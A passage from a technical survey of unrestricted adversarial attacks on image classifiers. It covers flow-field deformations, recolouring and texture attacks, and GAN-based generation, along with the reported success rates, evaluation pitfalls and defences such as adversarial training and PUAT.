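4. Repeat this for each candidate rival, and apply the field with the smallest maximum displacement. Stop if the classifier errs, and otherwise start again from the deformed image.

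Suppose the gap is 6 and only two pixels matter, with rates of 3 and 1 for horizontal movement. Step 2 moves them by 1.8 and 0.6 pixels, which closes the gap because 3 × 1.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 6. A real classifier isn't linear, so ADef usually needs several rounds, with averages between four and seven in the main experiments.

The rate Dᵢ is the product of how strongly the pixel's value affects the gap and how quickly the image changes around that pixel. In a patch of plain sky the image doesn't change, so Dᵢ is zero and moving a pixel has no effect. ADef therefore concentrates its displacements on edges. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in stAdv's flow fields.

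Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. On two MNIST networks, ADef succeeded on 99.9% and 99.5% of the correctly classified images. The largest displacement in an image averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels. On two ImageNet networks, the success rates were 98.9% and 99.8%, and the largest displacement averaged about 0.6 pixels.

They then widened the smoothing filter for one of the ImageNet networks, Inception-v3:

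| Filter width (standard deviation, pixels) | Success rate | Average largest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 99.1% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.7% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.5% | 1.17 |

Smoother deformations had to be larger and succeeded less often within the 3-pixel limit. Alaifari and colleagues caution that this limit may be too strict for a smooth field on a large photograph, so the lower rows probably understate what smooth deformations can do.

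Oddly, ADef's success rate on MNIST was only 7% and 20% on two networks adversarially trained with PGD, but 54% and 45% on the same two architectures trained with ADef itself. The team wanted similar tests on ImageNet before drawing a conclusion.

### Moving only the colours

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, made flow attacks harder to see by splitting the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and applying the flow field only to the colour channels. People notice distortions of colour less than distortions of brightness, which is also why image compression stores colour less precisely. The attack has no smoothness penalty, but a stricter version keeps every horizontal and vertical displacement below one pixel.

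On CIFAR-10, chroma-shift fooled the classifier on 98% of images, or 89% with the one-pixel limit, compared with 97% for stAdv. On a set of ImageNet-like photographs, the rates were 96%, 87% and 99% respectively. The tests excluded images with little colour, about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 10% of the photographs, so the rates over all images would probably be lower. Converting images to greyscale should block chroma-shift, which leaves brightness unchanged, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 93.7% to 86.3%.

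Aydin and colleagues then ran their own user study with ten photographs and no time limit. Participants saw the original next to a second image and judged whether the second was the same or slightly distorted. They answered "the same" for 87% of identical copies, 78% of chroma-shift images and 51% of stAdv images. The study is small and its reported counts are inconsistent, since 77 participants giving 30 answers each would produce 2,310 answers, but the paper reports 1,860.

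Liu and colleagues gave more than 20 participants up to 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in. Participants spotted over 90% of the stAdv images. The team's own attack, SSTA, moves pixels only within the most prominent object, and participants judged 89% of its images to be unmodified.

Giving viewers more time and asking them about edits would make stAdv easier to detect than in the original study, but the images may also have differed. The average LPIPS distance between the attacked images and the originals, computed from a neural network's internal activations, was 0.021 for Aydin and colleagues and 0.160 for Liu and colleagues. Some of that gap could come from how each team computed LPIPS. Even so, a reader can't tell from the name "stAdv" alone how distorted the images were.

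### Capping the displacement

Success rates have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues reported rates of 32% and 49% against CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD, and Aydin and colleagues reported 27%. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, a version of stAdv reduced such a network's accuracy from 84.8% to 16.0%, equivalent to a success rate of about 81%. We can't tell from these figures which network was the most robust, because the networks and optimisers differed and the amount of deformation could differ too.

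The usual remedy is to cap the displacement. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) let each pixel take its value from a point at most 1.6 pixels away along each axis. The search then works like PGD, but on displacements instead of pixel values.

A fixed cap allows the same deformations for every classifier, however large its logits are. Robust accuracy is then well defined, and results from two papers are comparable if both used the same cap, the same images and a strong search. SSTA doesn't have a fixed cap, because its budget changes during the search.

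The size of a stAdv budget also depends on its unit. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), for example, tested models with a budget of 0.05. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is 1.6 pixels if the budget is a fraction of the image's width, 0.8 pixels if coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, and 0.05 pixels if the unit is pixels. The budget is also a different quantity from Xiao and colleagues' weight τ, which has the same value.

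A cap alone limits how far pixels move but not how unevenly they move, which is the opposite of the penalty's weakness. Under Jordan and colleagues' cap, two neighbouring pixels can each move 1.6 pixels in opposite directions. A tester who wants small, smooth deformations has to limit both distance and unevenness.

A capped flow attack does not cover the rotations in the previous section either. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 30 degrees moves its corner pixels by almost 10 pixels along one axis, far beyond the cap.

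### Local shuffling

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, examined flow attacks on examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 (photographs of everyday objects). The attacks mostly shuffled pixels within small regions, whatever the weight on the smoothness penalty, and left the overall shape in place. Flow attacks are often described as geometric, which suggests that they bend the whole image, as a distorting lens would.

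Sun and colleagues give two reasons why the attack shuffles nearby pixels. Swapping nearby values where colours change sharply is enough to fool the classifier, and the objective does not require a coherent change of shape such as a rotation. The penalty fits this explanation, because it is no larger for a sudden jump in the field than for a gradual change. The ADef experiment also fits, since forcing the field to be smoother made the attack less successful. However, the evidence for the shuffling itself is visual, and Sun and colleagues did not measure what share of the displacement was local. Xiao and colleagues described their own flow fields as locally smooth, though they also saw pixels along an edge move in different directions.

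If the attack works by local shuffling, it should behave more like pixel noise than like a rotation, and Sun and colleagues' tests support this. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised average accuracy under flow attacks from 9% to 72%, but lowered it under rotations, shifts and similar transformations from 57% to 19%. The 57% and 19% figures are probably too high because the team used a gradient search, which misses many harmful rotations.

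A stAdv score is therefore weak evidence about how a classifier handles changes of shape or viewpoint. To test robustness to bent pages or lens distortion, a tester should restrict the flow field to wide, gradual deformations, as ADef does with a broad filter. The tester should also run a separate grid of rotations and shifts.

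## Changing colours and textures

An attacker can change an image's colours instead of moving its pixels with a flow field. People identify objects more by shape than by colour, so they can recognise a car in a colour they have never seen on one. But a classifier may have learned to rely on colour.

Some colour attacks choose only two numbers for the whole image, while others use a neural network to recolour it. An attack that chooses few numbers can still change the image a lot, and the simplest attack makes some of the largest changes.

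### One shift of hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers by adding one amount to the hue of every pixel in an image and another to the saturation, while leaving the value unchanged. Hue, saturation and value (HSV) describe a pixel's colour in place of red, green and blue. Hue is a position on a colour wheel that runs from red at 0 degrees through green at 120 and blue at 240, then back to red. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the purest colour. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers.

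A pure red pixel is (1, 0, 0) in red, green and blue. Rotating its hue by 120 degrees makes it pure green, (0, 1, 0). Its value is still 1, but the L∞ distance between the two colours is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Value is only a rough measure of brightness, because pure green looks much brighter than pure red. A common greyscale formula converts the red pixel to 0.30 and the green one to 0.59.

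The attack makes up to 1,000 random draws of hue and saturation and stops at the first one that changes the prediction. The hue can take any value on the colour wheel. The range for saturation changes starts at zero and widens with each draw, so the attack tries small changes first. It needs only the model's predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first draw, which changes only the hue, changed the prediction for more than 14% of the images.

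A tester can also search hue and saturation shifts on a grid, as Engstrom and colleagues did with rotations. For example, 72 hue shifts and 11 saturation shifts make 792 combinations. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) instead uses gradients to adjust hue and saturation. Laidlaw and Feizi found that the gradient of the conversion to HSV has abrupt jumps and had to use an approximation, which a grid search avoids because it needs no gradients.

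Later papers call this attack SAE, SemAdv or SemanticAdv. "SemanticAdv" is also the name of a different attack that edits attributes of faces, so the name in a results table could refer to either.

### One function for all colours

Laidlaw and Feizi's functional attack, ReColorAdv, recolours every pixel with the same function f, which gives the attacker more choice than a single shift. The attacker defines f by choosing new colours for a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 colours and interpolating between them. This takes 49,152 numbers, three for each colour in the grid, so the attack uses PGD and needs white-box access.

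Suppose two pixels are both (0.50, 0.20, 0.20), a dull red. An additive attack with a budget of 8/255 can raise the red in one to 0.53 and lower it in the other to 0.47, which puts a speckle in a flat patch of colour. ReColorAdv can make a larger change, raising the red to 0.60 in one version of the attack, but it must give both pixels the same new colour, so the patch stays flat. The function doesn't depend on position, so a car and a roof of exactly the same red must also change together.

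To keep the image plausible, the attack caps how far any colour can move and adds a penalty when f moves similar colours in different directions. The penalty has the same form as stAdv's, but it compares neighbouring colours instead of neighbouring pixels.

The main version works in CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness from colour and in which distances roughly match the differences people see. It limits changes to 0.06 on each axis, after each axis is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper equates this limit to 6 units of lightness and 3 units on each colour axis, but its rescaling formula gives 12 units on each colour axis. Anyone repeating the attack should therefore report the rescaled limit.

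On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv lowered the accuracy of a normally trained network from 92.2% to 3.0%. The version that directly changes red, green and blue values lowered it to 5.9%, and its changes were easier to see.

The function can still treat light and dark shades of one colour differently. With a finer grid along the lightness axis, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Laidlaw and Feizi used a coarser grid along that axis to prevent this. Researchers can test for this fault by attacking photographs of plain, shaded objects and checking whether each object still has one colour.

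### Colour filters

Photo-editing software often changes colours with a curve that maps each old value of a channel to a new one. Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE) searches for a curve, made of K straight pieces, that makes the classifier err. As *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) explains, each piece has a parameter that starts at 1/K, which leaves the image unchanged. The attacker uses gradients to adjust these parameters, with a penalty for moving them away from 1/K.

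With four pieces, each initially covers a quarter of the output range. If the first piece grows to cover 0.35 of the range and the others shrink to make room, an input of 0.25 becomes 0.35, and the dark parts of the picture get lighter.

*ALA* (2022) applies a similar filter to lightness alone. Its basic curve never decreases, so a pixel that starts lighter than another can't end up darker.

ACE gives each colour channel its own curve, whereas ReColorAdv's function can make the new red value depend on the old green and blue values. Using a separate function for each channel weakens the attack only slightly. When Laidlaw and Feizi restricted ReColorAdv in this way, the network's accuracy under attack rose from 8.2% to 9.3% in the RGB colour space and from 4.4% to 8.4% in CIELUV.

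### Choosing colours by region

None of these attacks takes account of what the picture shows, so they can change skin as readily as wallpaper. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) uses a segmentation network to label each pixel as one of 150 kinds of region, and treats four kinds as sensitive: people, vegetation, sky and water. It leaves the colours of people unchanged, and draws the changes for vegetation, sky and water from ranges based on human recommendations for colouring such regions. It can give everything else any colour.

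ColorFool keeps lightness fixed and changes colours at random, starting with small changes and allowing larger ones with each trial. It needs only the classifier's output, not its gradients. It changed the predictions of a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) for 91.7% of ImageNet images, and those of a CIFAR-10 version for 97.5% of images.

Natural Color Fool (NCF) takes its colours from photographs. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, collected 20 typical sets of colours for each of 150 kinds of region. For a new image, the attack picks a set for each region at random and combines them, in proportion to the regions' areas, into one target palette. It then recolours every pixel x by

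x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′

where μ is the image's average colour, μ′ is the palette's average, and T is a 3 by 3 matrix chosen so that the new colours are spread in the same way as the palette's.

NCF builds its palette from natural colours for each region, but recolours the whole image with a single formula. The formula matches the average and spread of the whole palette, so the sky may not get one of the colours collected for skies.

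The attacker tries 50 palettes on a substitute model, keeps the most harmful, and uses the substitute's gradients to adjust T by up to 0.2 per entry. After ten rounds of this, the attacker submits the best result to the target. The attack therefore needs no access to the target's parameters.

### Steering a colourisation network

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduces cAdv, an attack that recolours an image using a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network receives the lightness of the image and a few dots of colour, called hints, and fills in the rest. The attacker uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier predicts a chosen wrong class. The colourisation network doesn't change during the attack, and it has learned to use plausible colours that stop at the edges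 of objects.

A road is nearly always grey, whereas an umbrella can be almost any colour. To preserve predictable colours such as the road's, Bhattad and colleagues divided each image into eight groups of similar colours and measured how certain the colourisation network was about each group. They then gave the network 50 hints taken from the original colours of the four most certain groups. With 500 hints, the results often looked unrealistic, because the colours had to match all the hints and also fool the classifier.

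On images from ten ImageNet classes, cAdv made a ResNet-50 predict the attacker's chosen class 99.8% of the time. The HSV attack succeeded on only 1.2% of images. It adjusts just two numbers, so it can make a classifier err but has little control over which error it makes. In a user study, workers picked cAdv's images as the realistic ones almost as often as the originals.

When the team let the attack change the colourisation network itself, the colours became unrealistic and shifted towards those of the target class. Images targeted at "golf cart" took on a grass-like green tint. In an image of a car targeted at "tench", a fish, the road turned blue. The classifier had apparently learned to associate those colours with those classes.

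### Transferring texture

Bhattad and colleagues' other attack, tAdv, copies the texture of one image onto another. It measures texture with a pretrained network whose layers detect visual features. For a pair of features from neighbouring layers, the attack multiplies their strengths at each position and adds up the products. These sums record which features occur together but not where, because rearranging the positions doesn't change the total. For example, if the strengths are 2 and 3 at one position and 0 and 1 at another, the sum is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6, even if the two positions are swapped.

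The attacker changes the pixels to minimise

α · L_texture + β · L_class

L_texture is the difference between the two images' sums, and L_class is large when the classifier gives the chosen class a low probability. The main setting was α = 250 and β = 0.001. The texture comes from the image of the chosen class that most resembles the original in the network's features. The attack doesn't limit how much a pixel can change, so it relies on this close match and on stopping after 14 optimisation steps to keep the image realistic.

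The attack needs gradients. It made a ResNet-50 predict the chosen class for 98% or 99% of images (the paper gives both figures for the same setting). With β = 0, which removes the classifier from the objective, 25% of the images still received the chosen class. The paper also lists rates of 96% or more for β = 0 with larger values of α, but these are identical to the figures for β = 0.0001, so one set may be a copying error.

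Label preservation is harder to judge for texture than for colour, because an image that takes on enough of another class's texture may start to look like that class to people too. A tester can raise α in steps, ask people to name the object at each step, and keep only the settings at which they still give the original label.

### Comparing the success rates

Yuan and colleagues ran six colour attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The table shows the percentage that each network misclassified. For the first three columns, the attacker crafted the images against ResNet-18, then also tested them on VGG-19 and ViT-S, a vision transformer. For the last two, the attacker crafted them against Inception-v3. "Trained" is an adversarially trained ResNeXt, and "grey" is VGG-19 with every image first converted to greyscale.

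| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-S | Trained | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| HSV shift | 93 | 47 | 45 | 50 | 34 |
| ReColorAdv | 99 | 40 | 21 | 24 | 34 |
| ACE | 99 | 26 | 22 | 29 | 31 |
| ColorFool | 93 | 28 | 36 | 46 | 31 |
| NCF | 93 | 72 | 53 | 60 | 38 |
| cAdv | 100 | 41 | 34 | 33 | 28 |

These rates include photographs that the network misclassified without any attack, so each should be compared with the top row. ReColorAdv, for example, added only about four points to the error of the adversarially trained network.

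All six attacks worked on the network they targeted, but their success on other networks varied widely. NCF transferred best, and the crude HSV shift often transferred better than more elaborate attacks. Each attack ran with its own default settings, and some changed the images much more than others, so these results don't show that NCF or the HSV shift is a better method.

Converting these transferred images to greyscale removed most of their effect. It worked best against cAdv, which keeps the original lightness. After conversion, cAdv added only about one point of error. But the conversion alone raised VGG-19's error on unaltered photographs from 11% to 27%.

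Converting images to greyscale is a much weaker defence against an attacker who can take the conversion into account. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 network on greyscale images and attacked it directly with ReColorAdv. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 4.1% because the attack can change lightness as well as colour.

Filters that remove noise help less against recolouring than against pixel attacks, because recolouring changes large areas evenly. Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring attack, cAdv, still succeeded 38% to 52% of the time after JPEG compression, compared with about 12% for two standard pixel attacks. The versions of cAdv that kept more of the original colours succeeded less often after compression.

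*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. On a ResNet-50, the HSV attack succeeded 88% of the time, ReColorAdv 96%, cAdv 97% and tAdv 99%. The same images fooled EfficientNet-B7 29%, 19%, 35% and 22% of the time, respectively. The paper labels these as targeted attacks, but the HSV attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time in Bhattad and colleagues' targeted test, which suggests that Du, Liu and colleagues counted any wrong class as a success. All the classifiers in the comparison date from before 2020, so it does not show how newer models would perform.

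Fazlija and colleagues also returned to the HSV attack in 2025 for their first experiment with human raters. Other recent work attacks colourisation networks instead of classifiers. *Uncolorable Examples* (2025) adds faint noise to a greyscale picture so that the network produces dull colours, and *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (2026) aims for unsuitable colours.

### Green skies and blue egrets

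Shifting every hue in a picture by 240 degrees turns a blue sky green and green grass red. People can still name the objects, so the label may be correct, but the change is obvious. ColorFool's colour ranges don't rule out such obvious changes, since its range for sky excludes red and yellow but includes a strong green.

Automatic quality scores can miss unrealistic colours. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that a version of ColorFool without its colour ranges produced such colours. They also scored the images with NIMA, a network trained to predict how people rate photographs. On ImageNet images made to fool a ResNet-50, both versions scored 5.24, and the original images scored 5.23. Yuan and colleagues also used NIMA, so their scores are weak evidence that NCF's colours look natural.

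Before relying on such a score, a tester should compute it for deliberately miscoloured images. If the score doesn't drop, people have to judge the colours instead.

Recolouring can also change the correct label. ImageNet has separate classes for the great egret, which is white, and the little blue heron. If an attack turns an egret blue and the classifier predicts "little blue heron", the prediction may be correct. To find such cases, a tester can show people the recoloured image without the original and ask them to choose from a list that includes the similar classes. Reporting the success rate for each class shows whether a few colour-dependent classes account for much of the attack's success. CIFAR-10 largely avoids the problem because its classes, such as frog, depend little on colour.

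ColorFool and NCF also depend on accurate segmentation. If the segmentation network labels a face as part of a wall, ColorFool may give the face any colour. The segmentation can also be too coarse, since 150 kinds of region can't distinguish all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To check whether segmentation errors affected a result, a tester can draw the regions by hand for a sample of images, rerun the attack, and see whether the success rate falls or the images look more natural.

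### Training on colour changes

The simplest defence is to train on recoloured images. Hosseini and Poovendran added copies of the training images with random hue and saturation shifts to the training data. The network's accuracy under their attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. They expected the network to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

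Laidlaw and Feizi used adversarial training, using ReColorAdv to change the colours of the training images. The table shows the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training designed for pixel changes.

| Training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | L∞, 8/255 | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| On ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
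| On L∞ changes | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 26.6% |

Training on ReColorAdv helped a lot against ReColorAdv but very little against the other attacks. The networks trained on pixel changes did better against ReColorAdv than the network trained on ReColorAdv, though they were less accurate on unaltered images.

This benefit does not extend to large colour changes. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network from 87.3% to 8.4%. ColorFool succeeded on 99.9% of images against a CIFAR-10 network that combined adversarial training on pixel changes with another defence. This is probably because ReColorAdv's cap keeps its changes fairly close to an L∞ ball, while a hue shift can move a pixel as far outside the ball as the range of pixel values allows.

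The accuracy of the network trained on ReColorAdv also depends on how long the attacker searches. Under ReColorAdv, it was 50.2% after 100 steps and 45.8% after 300, so a longer search might lower it further.

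## Changing attributes and generating images with GANs

Recolouring does not change an object's shape or pose. An attacker with a generative model can also add glasses to a face, make the face look older, or produce a new handwritten digit with no source image. The first attacks of this kind, from 2017 to 2019, used generative adversarial networks (GANs). In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) describe a later move to diffusion models.

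A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make that harder. After training, nearby codes usually produce similar images, so an attacker can change an image by changing its code. A conditional GAN also takes a label y, and its output g(z, y) should be an image of class y. One version, the AC-GAN, adds an auxiliary classifier that learns to predict the labels of real and generated images. The generator is also trained to produce images that this classifier matches to the requested label.

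Researchers call the set of realistic images the manifold, and they call a search through latent codes an on-manifold search. A trained generator covers that set only roughly, so the second term is not strictly accurate.

### Editing the attributes of a photograph

An attribute editor takes a photograph x and a list of numbers a, one for each attribute, such as age or glasses. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, kept the photograph and the editor fixed and used gradients to adjust a until the classifier erred. Like stAdv, the attack works on the gap between class scores, and here it aims to remove the correct class's lead over its best rival. (The printed formula has the two scores the wrong way round, which would make the loss zero before the attack begins.)

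The target was a gender classifier that was 99.7% accurate on unaltered images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The table shows its accuracy on 500 edited photographs. Fader Networks and AttGAN are two attribute editors. The last column gives the result of trying ten random settings and keeping the worst.

| Editor and attributes | Gradient search | Worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fader: glasses | 52% | 89% |
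| Fader: age | 35% | 96% |
| Fader: nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader: age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| AttGAN: five attributes | 70% | 33% |
| AttGAN: six attributes | 39% | 40% |

Gradient search did much better than random draws with the Fader Networks, but much worse with the five-attribute AttGAN. The six AttGAN attributes include those five, so a perfect search would do at least as well with six. Trying ten random settings did worse with six than with five, so the figures partly reflect luck in the search. A tester should run both searches and count an image as correctly classified only if neither one makes the classifier get it wrong.

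These accuracies are correct only if each edited face keeps its original label. That is a reasonable assumption for glasses, but the AttGAN attributes include a moustache, which could change the gender people see. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate, so an edit to one may alter others. Some of their edited faces had severe visual faults, although the classifier still labelled them correctly.

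*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) mixes the internal features of an image with those of an edited version. The attacker fixes the editor and the attribute to change, then adjusts the weight given to each version. If a feature has a value of 2 in the original and 6 in the edited version, a weight of 0.25 on the edited version gives 3. The weights can differ across features, so the attacker can adjust many numbers while editing only one attribute.

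Qiu and colleagues tested face recognition and street scenes. They report high success rates for targeted attacks, with both white-box and black-box access, and say that existing defences failed. In face recognition, the label is a person's identity, so people checking the images have to decide whether the edited face still belongs to the same person, which is harder than naming an object.

### Searching for a new image of a class

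Song and colleagues did without a source photograph. Their attacker chooses a class A that people should see and a class B that the target model should predict. Starting from a random code z⁰, the attacker uses gradients to find a code z that minimises

−log f(B | g(z, A)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(A | g(z, A))

Here f(B | ·) is the probability the target classifier assigns to class B, c(A | ·) is the probability the auxiliary classifier assigns to class A, and m is the length of the code.

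The first term rewards images that the target assigns to class B. The second penalises each number in the code only for moving more than ε from its starting value. With ε = 0.1, moving a number from 0.40 to 0.45 adds nothing to the sum, while moving it to 0.60 adds 0.1. Without this term, searches from different starting codes might all end at the same image. The third term penalises images that the auxiliary classifier does not assign to class A.

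Song and colleagues dropped the third term in all their MNIST experiments, which produced the best-known results, by setting λ₂ to 0. Only the requested label and the penalty on movement kept those images in class A. They used the auxiliary classifier for CelebA and for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

If a search fails after a fixed number of steps, the attacker draws a new starting code and tries again, so every image in the results fooled the target. Five workers then labelled each image, with an option for images that showed no valid class. The paper's "success rate" is the share of images for which the majority chose class A. It measures how often the images were valid, not how hard the target was to fool, because a more robust target would only lead to more restarts.

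| Target | Dataset | Images with the intended label | Success of pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First certified defence | MNIST | 86.6% | at most 35.0% |
| Second certified defence | MNIST | 88.8% | at most 5.8% |
| Adversarially trained | MNIST | 85.2% | 10.4% |
| Adversarially trained | SVHN | 84.2% | 59.9% |
| Adversarially trained | CelebA | 91.1% | 20.5% |

The last two columns have different denominators, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much stronger the new attack was. The table shows that these defences left many errors outside the Lp ball. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a budget, here 0.1, can alter specific predictions. Those proofs still hold, because they cover small changes to given images, not new images.

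Workers could also tell the generated images from real ones more easily than the labels suggest. Shown a generated image beside a real one, they picked out the generated one 77% of the time for the first certified defence and 78% for the second, compared with 50% for random guessing. When PGD had budgets large enough to fool the same models about as often, workers spotted its images 93% and 88% of the time. The generated digits therefore looked more realistic than those heavily altered by PGD.

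Most of the errors did not carry over to a second network. Song and colleagues tested the valid images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network on a network with the same design but ordinary training. This second network classified 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of unaltered test images. When the attacker also added noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel, the second network's accuracy fell to 78.3%.

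### Searching near a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept a source image but searched through latent codes instead of pixels. Besides a generator, they trained an inverter, a network that converts an image x into a code z′. The attack then works outwards from that code:

1. Draw a batch of random codes whose distance from z′ lies between r and r + Δr, starting at r = 0.
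2. Generate an image from each code and ask the classifier for its prediction.
3. If no prediction differs from the one for x, increase r by Δr and repeat.
4. Otherwise, return the image whose code is closest to z′.

The attacker needs only the classifier's predicted classes. A second version of the search starts with a wide range and narrows it, which made it about four times faster, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). On handwritten digits, the changes appeared around the strokes rather than as noise scattered over the image.

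The intended label here is the source image's label, whereas Song and colleagues use the class they asked the generator to produce. The source label is most reliable when the latent code has moved only a little. The search has to move the code further to fool a more robust classifier, so the digit itself is more likely to have changed.

The search also compares each new prediction with the classifier's own prediction for x. If that prediction was wrong, an attack counted as successful may have corrected it. Because the inverter is imperfect, the image generated from z′ may differ from x before the search begins. A tester should therefore start with correctly classified images, generate an image from each unperturbed z′, and exclude cases where the prediction has already changed.

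### When the generator gets the label wrong

Suppose an attacker requests 100 images of the digit 4, and the target model predicts another digit for 80 of them. People then label all 100 and find that 12 of the 80 don't show a 4, and that the target classified those 12 correctly. One of the other 20 doesn't show a 4 either.

The apparent success rate is 80%, but only 68 images are adversarial examples of the kind the attacker wanted. They make up 68% of all the images and 85% of the 80 that seemed to fool the model, which is the figure Song and colleagues report. They also make up 78% of the 87 images that really show a 4, which is the best of the three measures of the target's robustness. To calculate it, a tester must also have people label some of the images that did not fool the model.

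Generator errors matter more as the classifier gets better. If 12 of every 100 generated images don't match the requested label, a perfect classifier will still appear to fail on 12% of them. An attacker who keeps searching until the prediction differs from the requested label would overestimate the failure rate even more. Against a perfect classifier, every image the search returned would be a generator error, and the attack's apparent success rate could reach 100%.

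Checking a random sample of the generator's output isn't enough to confirm that the adversarial images match their requested labels, because the attack selects images on which the target classifier disagrees with the requested label, and generator errors are more common among those.

Song and colleagues argue that when the target classifier's label for a generated image differs from the intended class, the classifier is usually wrong. A generator turns a short code into many pixel values, which the classifier reduces to a few scores. They prove that, for random linear functions, the bound on the average change in each output is smaller with fewer inputs and more outputs. A small change to the code should therefore change the image less than a small change to the image changes the classifier's scores. They do not prove this for real networks, and a small average change across an image can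 still turn one digit into another.

The error rate varied by class in their own human labels. Workers confirmed 97% and 96% of the intended 8s made against the two certified defences, but only 48% and 57% of the intended 1s. About half of the apparent successes for 1s were therefore invalid, although the overall figure was near 87%.

The auxiliary classifier cannot replace the workers because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, an image can receive the right label from that classifier and still look unrealistic to people. The classifier also learned from the same data as the generator, so the two may share mistakes.

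### Training on generated images

A developer can generate such images during training and teach the classifier to give them the requested labels. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, because that attack's generator never changes. The training presumably used the attack's own images, since the attack had already fooled networks trained with PGD. The same defence failed against the paper's own attack, which fine-tunes the generator against the target classifier. A classifier that resists images from one fixed generator may therefore have learned to handle only the kinds of images that generator produces.

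*Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* introduces PUAT, a method that trains a generator and a classifier together. An attacker network changes a random code so that the image generated from it raises the classifier's loss, and the classifier learns to give that image the label requested from the generator. A discriminator compares generated images and their labels with real labelled images, which pushes the generator to produce images that match their labels. PUAT also uses unlabelled photographs, to which the classifier assigns provisional labels.

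The word "provable" refers to a theorem about the training objectives, by which a single classifier can reach the best possible accuracy on both ordinary images and generated adversarial ones. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfectly optimised networks. At the solution it describes, the generator's images and labels exactly follow the true distribution, as do the classifier's predictions. The generator would then make no label errors of its own, so the proof excludes the main weakness of these attacks. The theorem gives no certified accuracy for a trained network.

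The paper also gives bounds for limited data. One is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the learned and true distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. As printed, the formula never falls below √0.5, or about 0.71, even with unlimited data and perfect learning, so it guarantees little about how close the two distributions are.

The experiments are better evidence. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled training images. RST and PUAT also used 46,000 unlabelled images. RST labels these with a first classifier and then trains on pixel attacks. AutoAttack is a standard collection of pixel attacks.

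| Training | Unaltered | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack | Song and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 55.3% | 30.0% | 26.8% | 64.6% |
| RST | 71.8% | 44.7% | 41.8% | 89.0% |
| PUAT | 83.0% | 45.1% | 43.7% | 92.6% |

PUAT had the highest accuracy in every column, but part of its lead over ordinary training and TRADES probably comes from the unlabelled images. It also trained on pixel attacks, so the generated images alone do not explain its results against PGD. In a separate test that isolated the effect of the generated images, giving them more weight raised accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images up to a point, then lowered it.

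The last column is weak evidence of robustness. Three of the four networks were more accurate under the attack than on unaltered test images, and PUAT's accuracy was almost ten points higher. An attack should make images harder to classify, so either the search was weak or the generated images were easier than real ones. Comparing accuracy on generated images before and after the search would show which.

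PUAT's advantage did not hold on every dataset. On SVHN, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.4%, compared with 43.7% for RST. On CIFAR-100, it scored 52.0% on unaltered images, while ordinary training scored 59.0% with fewer images. PUAT therefore lost ordinary accuracy on that dataset, contrary to the claim in the paper's title of robustness without such a loss.

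## Generating and editing images with diffusion models

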